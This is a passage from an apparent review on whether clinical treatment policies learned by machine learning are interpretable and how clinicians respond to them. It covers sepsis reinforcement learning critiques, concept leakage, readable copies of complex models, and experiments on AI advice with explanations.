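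A real example is the policy in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026), which chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both. Its overall accuracy was 80%, but for fluids alone its precision was 0.05 and its recall 0.15. If the standard was what clinicians actually gave, as the setup suggests, the policy found 15% of the cases in which they gave only fluids, and only 5% of its recommendations for fluids alone were in such cases. It would therefore have recommended fluids alone about three times as often as clinicians gave them. Combining the policy with two models that predict treatments directly raised overall accuracy only to 83%, but it raised precision for fluids alone to 0.50 and recall to 0.60.

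These figures measure agreement with past practice rather than with a guideline. The records come from 2001–2012 and 2014–2015, so a policy could score well by repeating practices that guidelines have since changed.

### Reviewing the AI Clinician's advice

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues call their learned policy's decisions "clinically interpretable" and report that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses that matched its advice. That could happen even if the advice were useless. As *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out, the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture. If doctors depart from the advice mostly when a patient is deteriorating, patients with mismatched doses will die more often.

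In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) soon challenged the system by examining its advice for individual patients. The developers responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

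*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. It found 15 patient states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommended action at most 1% of the time. In one, most measurements were normal, and doctors had most often given no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid, about enough to keep an intravenous line open. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

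One patient in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid. The policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses 20 hours into her stay, which would probably have increased the risk to her lungs. She went home five days after the operation.

The likely cause is a shortage of examples. In the training data, only six patients in this state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived. The AI Clinician drops actions with fewer than five examples but otherwise doesn't adjust for the number of examples.

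Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended action least often. In 99 of them, the most common practice was to give no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of these states, including a large dose in 49. Because the researchers selected states where doctors rarely took the recommended action, these figures don't give an error rate for the whole policy. But the states made up 26% of the training data, which is too much to dismiss as a few odd cases.

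The reviewers also used the policy's own model to simulate what would happen next. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 53% were still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 5% in the records. Doctors would normally wean patients off the drug before they left. The reviewers could not have found this problem by looking only at recommended doses. It arose partly because the developers had cut off the records of long stays after 80 hours and entered the patient's eventual survival or death at that point, which the model treated as the end of the stay.

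A later study is more favourable. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a team that includes several of the AI Clinician's developers, used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards:

- no vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure
- the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure
- no fluid despite very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume
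- the maximum fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload

Clinicians' decisions met one of these definitions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, compared with 20,079 for the AI Clinician. After the researchers retrained the policy with a penalty for each hazard, its count fell to 18,929.

The two studies don't contradict each other. For the bypass patient, the policy recommended 212 mL of fluid an hour, below the overload hazard's threshold of 240 mL, and a vasopressor dose one-fifth of the second hazard's threshold. The advice that worried Ji and colleagues would therefore pass all four of the later tests. A policy can avoid the gross errors these tests catch and still overtreat stable patients.

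When blood pressure was below 55, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues found this more often in patients with low organ failure scores, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of the decisions classed as hazards were reasonable, and a policy that avoided them all wouldn't necessarily be better.

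### Policies with agreement built in

Some recent sepsis policies include guidelines or clinicians' habits in their design. *Delphi*, a 2026 system by Tao, Qin and colleagues, combines a neural network with if-then rules, some from guidelines and some from patterns in the data. In their example, a rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. A patient with a pressure of 55 and a lactate of 3.8 scores 0.9 on the first condition and 0.7 on the second, so the match is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The system multiplies this by a learned confidence in the rule, here 0.8, and the result, about 0.50, counts in favour of that dose.

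Training a policy with guideline rules may well make it safer. But if researchers then test the policy against the same rules, high agreement mainly shows that the training worked. Tao and colleagues also compared the policy's choices with doctors' recorded treatments and had eight intensive-care physicians rate its advice. Both are more independent tests.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, keep their policy close to clinicians instead. A language model learns to predict what clinicians would do and proposes several treatments at random from its predictions. A separate model then picks the one with the best estimated long-term result. If the language model gives a treatment a probability of p and proposes N candidates, the chance that the policy selects it is at most

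1 − (1 − p)^N

A treatment with a probability of 1% has a 7.7% chance of appearing among eight candidates, so the policy can recommend it at most that often. The AI Clinician, by contrast, always recommended the large doses in the bypass patient's state, although doctors had chosen them only about 1% of the time. Limiting rare treatments prevents some errors from small samples, but it would also suppress a better treatment that few doctors had tried. It does not help where common practice departs from the guideline.

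### When the policy may be right

A disagreement between a learned policy and a guideline can be hard to judge, as with the timing of vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines recommend adding vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches about 0.25–0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors in the OVISS study added it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37. The study's learned policy favoured adding it at a median of about 0.20, so a strict check against the guidelines would count many of its recommendations as errors.

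In the current (2026) sepsis guideline, SCCM suggests adding vasopressin when norepinephrine doses are escalating but gives no threshold. A recommendation to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 while that dose is rising fits this wording, so it can pass a test based on the 2026 guideline and fail one based on the older thresholds.

It is uncertain whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives. *ABC’S of AI* cites trials in which patients given vasopressin or similar drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The benefit estimated in OVISS was larger than these trials suggest, which is a reason for caution. However, later analyses of one trial suggest that vasopressin may help more when doctors start it at lower norepinephrine doses.

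Guidelines can also change after researchers have designed a policy. Kumar and colleagues reward their policy whenever blood pressure is above 65, which fits the general target. But the 2026 guideline suggests 60–65 for patients aged 65 or older, so for them the policy earns this reward only when their blood pressure is above the suggested range. This affects about half of the patients in one of the study's two datasets, where the median age is 66. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* still lists the best pressure target for the first hour as an open question.

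*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that parts of SEP-1, a US national quality measure for sepsis care, rest on weak evidence even though hospitals have to report on them. It also describes a conflict between such standards and individual treatment. A guideline can also be wrong for a particular patient. Ji and colleagues' second case was a man with advanced lung cancer who later chose comfort care with his family and doctors. After that, neither a guideline for restoring blood pressure nor a reward for survival matched his goals.

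Clinicians who review disagreements therefore need more options than "right" and "wrong". They could mark a recommendation as a clear error, as reasonable for this patient despite the guideline, or as a question the evidence hasn't settled. The policy needs to be changed if it makes clear errors, and open questions may justify a trial.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial for vasopressin, in which hospitals start the drug when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. A better result at 0.1 would support the direction of the OVISS policy's advice. It wouldn't validate the policy itself, because 0.20 was only the policy's median threshold, and a trial of fixed thresholds can't show whether the policy chose the right patients to start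 earlier or later.

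## Checking whether the policy itself can be read

The median norepinephrine dose at which the OVISS policy would add vasopressin is 0.20, but this figure only summarises the policy's advice. A doctor who wants to know why the policy would start vasopressin early for one patient and late for another needs to see the rule that produces the advice. Describing patients with named features doesn't by itself make that rule readable, as the best policy in the diabetes study shows.

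### Five models behind one recommendation

That policy uses the TIDE subset of 13 features, all of which an educator can name. Ferstad and colleagues estimated the gain from each message with a T-Learner, a method that trains a separate model for each action. They had five models, one for each of the four message types and one for sending no message, and each predicts the change in TIR after its action. The estimated gain from a message is its model's prediction minus the no-message model's prediction.

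The researchers trained their outcome models with a program that automatically tries various kinds of model and keeps the one that predicts best. They don't report which kind it chose, so the five models could be short lists of weights or collections of hundreds of decision trees.

If every model is a weighted sum, the difference between two of them is also a weighted sum. An educator would then have 52 weights to read, one per feature for each message type. Subtracting decision trees makes the policy harder to read. Two trees that each sort patients into 8 groups can produce up to 64 groups with different estimated gains, even if either tree alone would fit on a page.

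The study's plots show how the estimated gain varies with one feature at a time, but they aren't enough to work out a recommendation. A more direct check would be to rebuild the policy from weighted sums or small trees and estimate its benefit on the same test patients. If the estimate stayed close to 6.6 points, the clinic could use the readable version with little loss of benefit.

### Two policies with the same three inputs

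Suppose two policies use only three yes-or-no features: whether TIR is below 65% (L), whether it dropped by more than 15 points (D), and whether the patient has no pump (N). Policy A sends a message if at least two of the three are true. Policy B sends one if the estimated gain is at least 3 points, where

gain = 1 + 3L + D + 2N − 3LD − 4LN + DN + 3LDN

| Low TIR | Large drop | No pump | Policy A | Policy B's estimate | Policy B |
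|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No message | 1 | No message |
| Yes | No | No | No message | 4 | Message |
| No | Yes | No | No message | 2 | No message |
| No | No | Yes | No message | 3 | Message |
| Yes | Yes | No | Message | 2 | No message |
| Yes | No | Yes | Message | 2 | No message |
| No | Yes | Yes | Message | 5 | Message |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Message | 4 | Message |

The 13-year-old has a low TIR and a large drop. Without a pump, she gets a message under both policies, but with one, she gets a message only under policy A. Under policy B, pump users with a low TIR get a message only if they haven't had a large drop, while similar patients without a pump get one only if they have.

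Plotting one feature at a time would not reveal this. If all eight patient types are equally common, policy B's average estimate is higher for patients with a low TIR (3 versus 2.75), a large drop (3.25 versus 2.5) and no pump (3.5 versus 2.25), all of which match clinical expectations.

With three yes-or-no features, a clinic can print all eight cases in a table and read policy B from it. Thirteen such features would need 8,192 rows, and several features in the TIDE subset are numeric.

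### Reading a tree and following one path

In a decision tree, the answers to a series of questions lead to a leaf, which gives the prediction. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* examined how large such a tree has to be for rheumatoid arthritis. The researchers fitted trees of different sizes to doctors' choices and scored them at visits where the doctor switched treatment. A near-optimal tree, using the current observations, the last treatment and a summary of the patient's history, needed about 30 leaves. A tree that used only the last treatment could have no more than 5–10 leaves.

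A tree with 30 leaves contains 29 questions, but if it is evenly balanced, no patient needs more than five of them. The researchers therefore describe the whole tree as possibly too difficult to understand, but its individual paths as fairly short.

Whether short paths are enough depends on the reader's task. A rheumatologist who follows one patient's path can see which facts led to the prediction and notice if one of them is out of date. She can't tell from that path what the tree predicts for patients with a history of cancer if the split on cancer history is on another branch. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the policy would have to read every branch.

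A study that calls a tree readable should report the number of leaves, the longest path and how performance changes as the tree shrinks. It should also refit the tree on resampled patients, because a small change in the data can produce different splits.

Another option is to search only among policies that people can follow. *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* does this for blood pressure treatment. The loss from requiring readability is then the difference in estimated benefit between the best policy overall and the best readable one.

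### Typical patients and point scores

With a prototype network, a doctor can look up the typical patient (the prototype) closest to the current one and judge whether the comparison makes sense. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, also proposes using prototypes to show where a new policy departs from current practice.

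Prototypes are easy to read, but the similarity measure may not be, because the network computes it from a learned embedding. A doctor sees which two patients the network matched but not why. To find out, one could compare the two on named features, then change one feature at a time, as in the intervention tests, and see which changes move the patient to another prototype.

A risk score is simpler. It adds up points for named facts, as policy A does with one point for each of its three features, and a doctor can recalculate it by hand. In the comparison of patient histories, a risk score did nearly as well as logistic regression on the decision whether to order an MRI scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease (an AUROC of 63.7 against 65.3). The main limitation is that simple points can't represent a feature whose effect changes direction. For example, no point score on L, D and N could reproduce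 policy B, where a large drop sometimes triggers a message and sometimes prevents one.

### How faithful is a readable copy?

A clinic that wants to keep a complex policy can train a simple model to imitate it. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of patients for whom the copy and the original give the same recommendation. Rudin's objection to such copies implies that a clinic has to know where the two disagree as well as how often.

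A copy of a policy can have high overall fidelity even if it fails completely on a rare treatment. If the original recommends a drug to 4% of patients and the copy never does, the copy can still score 96%. The arthritis study found a milder version of this problem when it compared logistic regression with a recurrent network at visits where treatment changed. The study fitted both models to doctors' choices rather than training one to imitate the other, but their agreement can be measured the same way. The two mostly agreed, but the regression tended to confuse a less common drug combination with more common treatments.

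Fidelity should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In the diabetes clinic, each policy selects a quarter of the patients. Two policies that selected patients at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them, so a fidelity of 70% would be poor. A better report would give the percentage of patients selected by the original policy that the copy also selects, which is 25% by chance, and the agreement for each message type. Both should be measured on patients whose data were not used to fit the copy.

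### Named concepts that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the first step converts an X-ray into concepts such as "bone spurs", and the second uses only those concepts to predict how severe the arthritis is. The study found that such models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and they also seem to offer a readable second step.

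The weakness is that the first step usually outputs a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose a network uses the 13-year-old's glucose trace to estimate how likely it is that she skipped insulin before dinner. Estimates of 0.20 and 0.24 both mean "probably not", but the difference may reflect something else, such as whether she uses a pump, and a policy can learn to use it. Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the final answer.

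*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) showed early on that a network trained on both steps together learned information about the final answer in the layers before the concept layer. The study also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence an output. On photographs of birds, the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs.

Training the concepts first, without reference to the final task, doesn't solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", using images of handwritten digits with all fours and fives removed. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. Neither concept was ever true, so the second network should have been right 50%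 of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probability of "four" depends on how much a digit resembles a four, which also gives information about which digit it is.

Their second demonstration used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the final answer was yes if at least two were true. The model had named outputs for only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the third concept decides the answer half the time. The model reached 0.999 because the two outputs also encoded the third concept, and each output predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.75. Someone who read the second step as a rule about two concepts would therefore have misunderstood it.

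These demonstrations suggest two tests. The first is to try to predict each concept from the outputs named after the others. If the concepts are truly independent, the AUROC should be about 0.5. The second compares probabilities with plain yes-or-no values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the final answer, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts, ĉ is the set of probabilities, and H is the remaining uncertainty. In the three-concept example, the two true values determine the answer half the time and leave a 50/50 chance otherwise, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. Including the probabilities removes nearly all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is almost 0.5 bits. The test isolates leakage best when c holds the true values. If c holds rounded predictions, the result also counts legitimate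 information about the network's confidence in each concept.

One remedy is to round the probabilities to yes or no before the second step, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This blocks much of the leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry more information about the data than one might expect.

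TIR doesn't have this problem because a fixed formula computes it from glucose readings. It can correlate with other facts about a patient, but training can't encode extra information in it. Calculated clinical features have this advantage over learned features with clinical names.

### Recommendations only where doctors disagree

A policy can also become easier to read by making fewer recommendations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, did this for low blood pressure, using 15,653 intensive-care stays and 123 features. The policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both:

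1. Learn a measure of similarity between patients by training a model to predict clinicians' treatments.
2. Mark an hour as a decision point if at least two treatments were each common among similar patients, meaning that 20 or more had received them.
3. Group the decision points into regions, splitting any group in which patients on different treatments don't look alike.
4. Find the treatment with the best expected long-term result in each region, and follow clinicians' usual practice everywhere else.

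This reduced 102,844 hours of low blood pressure in the training data to 19 decision regions. The researchers learned three policies with different rewards and could show all three in one chart alongside clinicians' practice.

| Policy | Estimated score (higher is better) | Effective number of stays |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Rewarded for blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
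| Rewarded for low predicted mortality | −0.48 | 785 |
| Rewarded for survival | −0.30 | 705 |

All three policies scored higher than clinicians, though the scores are not survival rates. The effective sample sizes are large because the policies depart from usual practice in only a few situations, and the data contain examples of each option in all of them. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier attempts with the same data had effective sample sizes of a few hundred stays or fewer.

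Reading the policies revealed advice that needs investigation and that a single average score would have hidden. In two regions, the policies tended to recommend both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses. Patients in one of these regions also needed a lot of oxygen, so doctors may have held back fluids to protect their lungs. In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the policies recommended no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients may have been so ill that treatment made little difference in the data. Clinicians should not adopt that advice without further evidence.

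Clinicians' feedback also led the researchers to add features and to focus on patients with a mean pressure below 65. The survival policy's advantage over clinicians rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37.

The 19 recommendations are easy to read, but the boundaries of the regions are not. A doctor can see the average blood pressure, lactate and other measurements in each region, but a clustering procedure assigns patients to the regions. Zhang and colleagues hope that validated recommendations could become guidelines that need no computer at the bedside. Doctors would first need a short rule for recognising each region, and that rule would have to be tested to see how often it assigns patients correctly.

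### Restricting a policy to common treatments

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* builds a treatment policy from a readable model of what doctors already do. Matsson, Rao and colleagues fit decision trees to doctors' choices, so that each leaf contains patients who tend to get similar treatment. The policy may recommend only the k most common treatments in a patient's leaf. With k = 1, it recommends the most common one. With a larger k, it can either leave the choice to the doctor or pick the option with the best average outcome in the data.

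Most arthritis patients stay on their current drug, so a single tree splits on the previous drug early and then repeats many of the same splits in different branches. The researchers therefore used one tree to predict whether a doctor will switch treatment, another to predict the new drug, and a third for the first visit. These trees predicted doctors' choices better than a single tree (AUROC 94.9 against 92.0).

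A reader has to combine the probabilities from both trees to find what the policy recommends. Suppose the first tree gives a 60% chance of a switch, and the second gives the most likely new drug a 50% chance if there is a switch. That drug then has an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, while staying on the current drug has 40%. With k = 1, the policy recommends no change, although most doctors would switch.

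The table shows estimated results for 1,565 patients with arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. For arthritis, the value is 10 minus a disease activity score. For sepsis, survival counts as 100 and death as −100.

| Policy | Arthritis, value | Arthritis, effective patients | Sepsis, value | Sepsis, effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
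| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Any of the three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3–7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2–19 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

Random treatment has the highest estimate for sepsis, equivalent to 99% survival, because its effective sample is only about two patients. The two policies that follow common treatments without using outcomes have much larger effective samples. Choosing the treatment with the best outcome among the three most common reduces the effective samples to 17 and 7 patients, so its high estimates are unreliable too. For arthritis, always choosing the most common treatment is associated with disease activity 1.8 points lower than under doctors' practice.

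Treatment may not have caused this advantage. With k = 1, the estimate gives no weight to any patient whose doctor ever departed from the most common choice. Patients often stay on a drug because it works, so those who remain in the calculation may have been doing better anyway. The trees account for disease activity, which reduces this bias, but Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding may remain.

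The paper describes the policy as interpretable by design because it comes from trees. But the search allowed trees up to nine questions deep and selected among them by predictive performance rather than size. To check whether the policy can be read, a clinic would still have to count the leaves of all the trees it uses. Like other policies that stay close to practice, this one can't recommend a good treatment that few doctors have tried.

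### Attention weights and patient clusters in a sepsis policy

Kumar and colleagues call their sepsis system interpretable. Its policy is still a neural network, and they add attention weights, patient clusters and written explanations.

The attention weights show how much the network emphasises each of 30 features. In a plot for one patient, mean blood pressure has the greatest weight. That is clinically plausible, but the weight doesn't show whether low pressure makes the policy more or less likely to recommend a vasopressor. The study doesn't test whether changing a heavily weighted feature changes the recommendation. Adding attention to a baseline policy raised its agreement with recorded treatments from 60% to 74%, which is evidence that attention improves prediction, not that it makes the policy easier to read.

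For some patients, the attention plot doesn't explain the final recommendation, because the recommendation comes from one of two other models, XGBoost or TabNet. If either predicts with enough confidence that a patient needs fluids or a vasopressor, its choice overrides the network's. The plot doesn't show these overrides, or the feature importances from a separate analysis of an XGBoost model. In that analysis, blood oxygen was the most important feature, with almost four times the score of mean blood pressure. Ethnicity ranked sixth, above systolic blood pressure.

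To sort new patients by risk, the researchers compressed each patient's measurements with UMAP, found 124 clusters and grouped them into three bands by mortality. The "low risk" band includes any cluster with mortality of up to 40%, and the study describes these patients as needing no intervention. The table also lists clusters 97 and 108 in both the high-risk band, with 100% mortality, and the low-risk band, with at most 4.2%. A familiar label such as "low risk" could therefore mislead a doctor more than an unnamed cluster would.

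The table lists 39 clusters in which every patient died, each with at least 31 patients. Such perfect separation is suspicious because the clustering used sequences of up to 80 time points, so it may have drawn on measurements taken shortly before death, which aren't available when a patient arrives. Testing the clusters with measurements from only the first few hours would show how well they work at admission.

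Finally, a language model writes a rationale for each recommendation. It receives the patient's state, the chosen treatment and relevant medical text, but plays no part in choosing the treatment. One published example justifies a vasopressor by citing low blood pressure and high lactate. These are good reasons to give the drug, but the policy may have recommended it for other reasons. One could test the rationales by giving the language model a treatment the policy rejected. If it defended that treatment just as convincingly, its rationales would not help detect the policy's mistakes.

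## Testing understanding with clinicians

Whether an educator understands a policy depends partly on what she expects, how much she can keep in mind and how many patients she has to review that morning. A clinic therefore can't test her understanding with measurements that don't involve the policy's users, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree or how often a feature changes a recommendation. Policy B, for example, fits in a table of eight rows, but an educator who has read the table may still assume that a large drop in TIR always leads to a message, which is wrong for two of the four types of patient with a large drop. Of the four meanings of "interpretable", only the claim that clinicians can predict and correct a policy requires an experiment with people.

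### What to measure

Such an experiment can record several outcomes, and for each there is a way to score well without understanding anything:

| Outcome | What the clinician does | How to score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Says what the policy will recommend before seeing it | Give the most common answer, or apply the guideline |
| Error detection | Marks recommendations that contain a planted fault | Mark all of them |
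| Reliance | Decides, sees the advice and decides again | Always follow the advice, if most of it is good |
| Time | Works at her own pace | Answer carelessly |

To keep knowledge of the guideline from passing as knowledge of the policy, the test needs plenty of cases in which the two disagree.

Experiments have to measure clinicians' reliance on good and bad advice separately. Suppose one clinician follows 90% of good recommendations and 80% of bad ones, while another follows 70% and 20%. If 90% of recommendations are good, the first clinician is right in 83% of cases and the second in 71%, even though the first catches only 20% of the policy's mistakes. In an experiment with few bad recommendations, overall accuracy would therefore favor clinicians who follow the advice without checking it.

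Researchers often also ask clinicians how much they trust a system or how useful they find it. The answers may help predict whether a hospital will adopt the system, but they aren't evidence that clinicians understand it. They can also differ from what clinicians do.

### Ratings and decisions come apart

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe fluids and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases from a set of 24. The doctors always saw the patient's data, and in some cases also saw what colleagues had prescribed, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those doses with a chart of the features that mattered most.

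| Extra information | Average change in fluid, mL per hour | Average change in vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute | Time per case, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 |
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the explanation made no further difference. These averages measure how much doctors changed their doses in either direction, not whether the doses improved, and nobody knew the best dose for these patients.

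Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and some said the highlighted features made little physiological sense. The ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained advice. A developer could learn from such ratings whether doctors liked an explanation, but not whether it affected their prescriptions.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The first patient came with no advice, the second with a written recommendation, the third with a written recommendation and a chart of five features, and the fourth with a ranking of five possible treatments. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with text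 alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with each type of advice, compared with 33% without advice.

This experiment could have missed a moderate effect on decisions. Each condition had only 24 decisions, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The order of the conditions was also fixed, so the effect of more information can't be separated from the effect of practice. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with most clinicians, so 42% isn't an estimate of how often doctors would follow it in general.

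The recordings are more informative than the rates. Seven clinicians ignored the advice in all their decisions, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three either followed it fully or set it aside, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They took the fluid recommendation but not the vasopressor, changed the dose, or postponed one of the treatments. Such partial adoption matters because estimates of benefit assume that clinicians follow a recommendation in full. Of the 72 decisions made with advice, 36 differed from what most senior doctors chose without it. Only six of those fully matched the policy's recommendation, and the other 30 were combinations that neither the policy nor the senior doctors had chosen.

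Several clinicians also had trouble with familiar quantities. One had expected the recommendation to depend on central venous pressure and found that the chart listed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Another asked why a low blood urea nitrogen should lead to fluids and not to vasopressors. The chart didn't include the reason because it showed only why the patient belonged to one of the AI Clinician's 750 states, and the treatment came from a separate calculation of what had worked best in that state. A clinician-informed state representation could leave an educator with the same problem, because she would know which facts went into the policy but not why they led to this message.

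Clinicians also had difficulty with the named actions. The middle fluid level in the rebuilt system was 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The label was easy to read, but the clinician wouldn't order a dose like that. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having her legs raised. They knew what the policy was missing, which is part of being able to correct it.

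### Do explanations help clinicians reject bad advice?

Diagnosis is easier to test than treatment because it has a correct answer. Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* in December 2023. As Physician's Weekly (2023) describes it, clinicians read nine short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD each were to be the cause. They assessed two of the descriptions without AI, to establish a baseline. For others, they saw predictions from either a standard model or one the researchers had deliberately biased.

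According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the biased model's explanations pointed to irrelevant cues, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the explanations only highlighted parts of an image, so clinicians had to work out what each highlighted area represented. A written list that included "bone density" might have been harder to overlook, though the experiment didn't test this.

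More recent work mostly finds that explanations add little beyond the advice itself. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) has the setting closest to the diabetes clinic. Eight hospital clinicians chose insulin doses for the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart, and the researchers compared their doses with those of three specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar comparison in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans.

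| Measure | No AI | AI advice | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: average error, units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Insulin: confidence, 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |
| Brain scans: accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Explanations did not improve accuracy significantly over plain advice in either study. The explained advice always came last in both, so practice could account for some of the gain. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

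He and colleagues also replaced the explanations in ten cases with false ones, made by shuffling which feature went with which effect, while keeping the recommended dose the same. With false explanations, the benefit to clinicians shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. Clinicians therefore do read explanations and act on them, so it is important that the explanations are true. The study's method may not ensure this. The researchers fitted the explanations with penalties for effects that contradict medical knowledge, such as a rise in glucose counting towards less insulin. With the penalties, the share of the specialists' top factors that appeared among the explanation's ten main items rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But if the network did lower the dose for a bad reason, the penalties would favour an explanation that hid it, and a doctor would lose the chance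 to object.

But there is also some evidence that explaining a wrong prediction can help people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, a 2025 experiment, people without medical training whose first answer was wrong sometimes reached the right one after seeing the explanation for a prediction that was also wrong. An explanation may give people a reason to think again. Experiments that contain only correct advice can't show whether explanations of wrong advice help or mislead people. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

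Two simulation studies in intensive care mixed unsafe AI advice with safe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* first tested its six sepsis scenarios on other doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors prescribed doses before seeing the AI's, then changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Doctors whose first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a clinic couldn't easily identify in advance who needs protection from it.

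### Fewer features and visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether simple, transparent models are easier to use, though not in medicine. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they recruited 3,800 people online to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for the cases compared, the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

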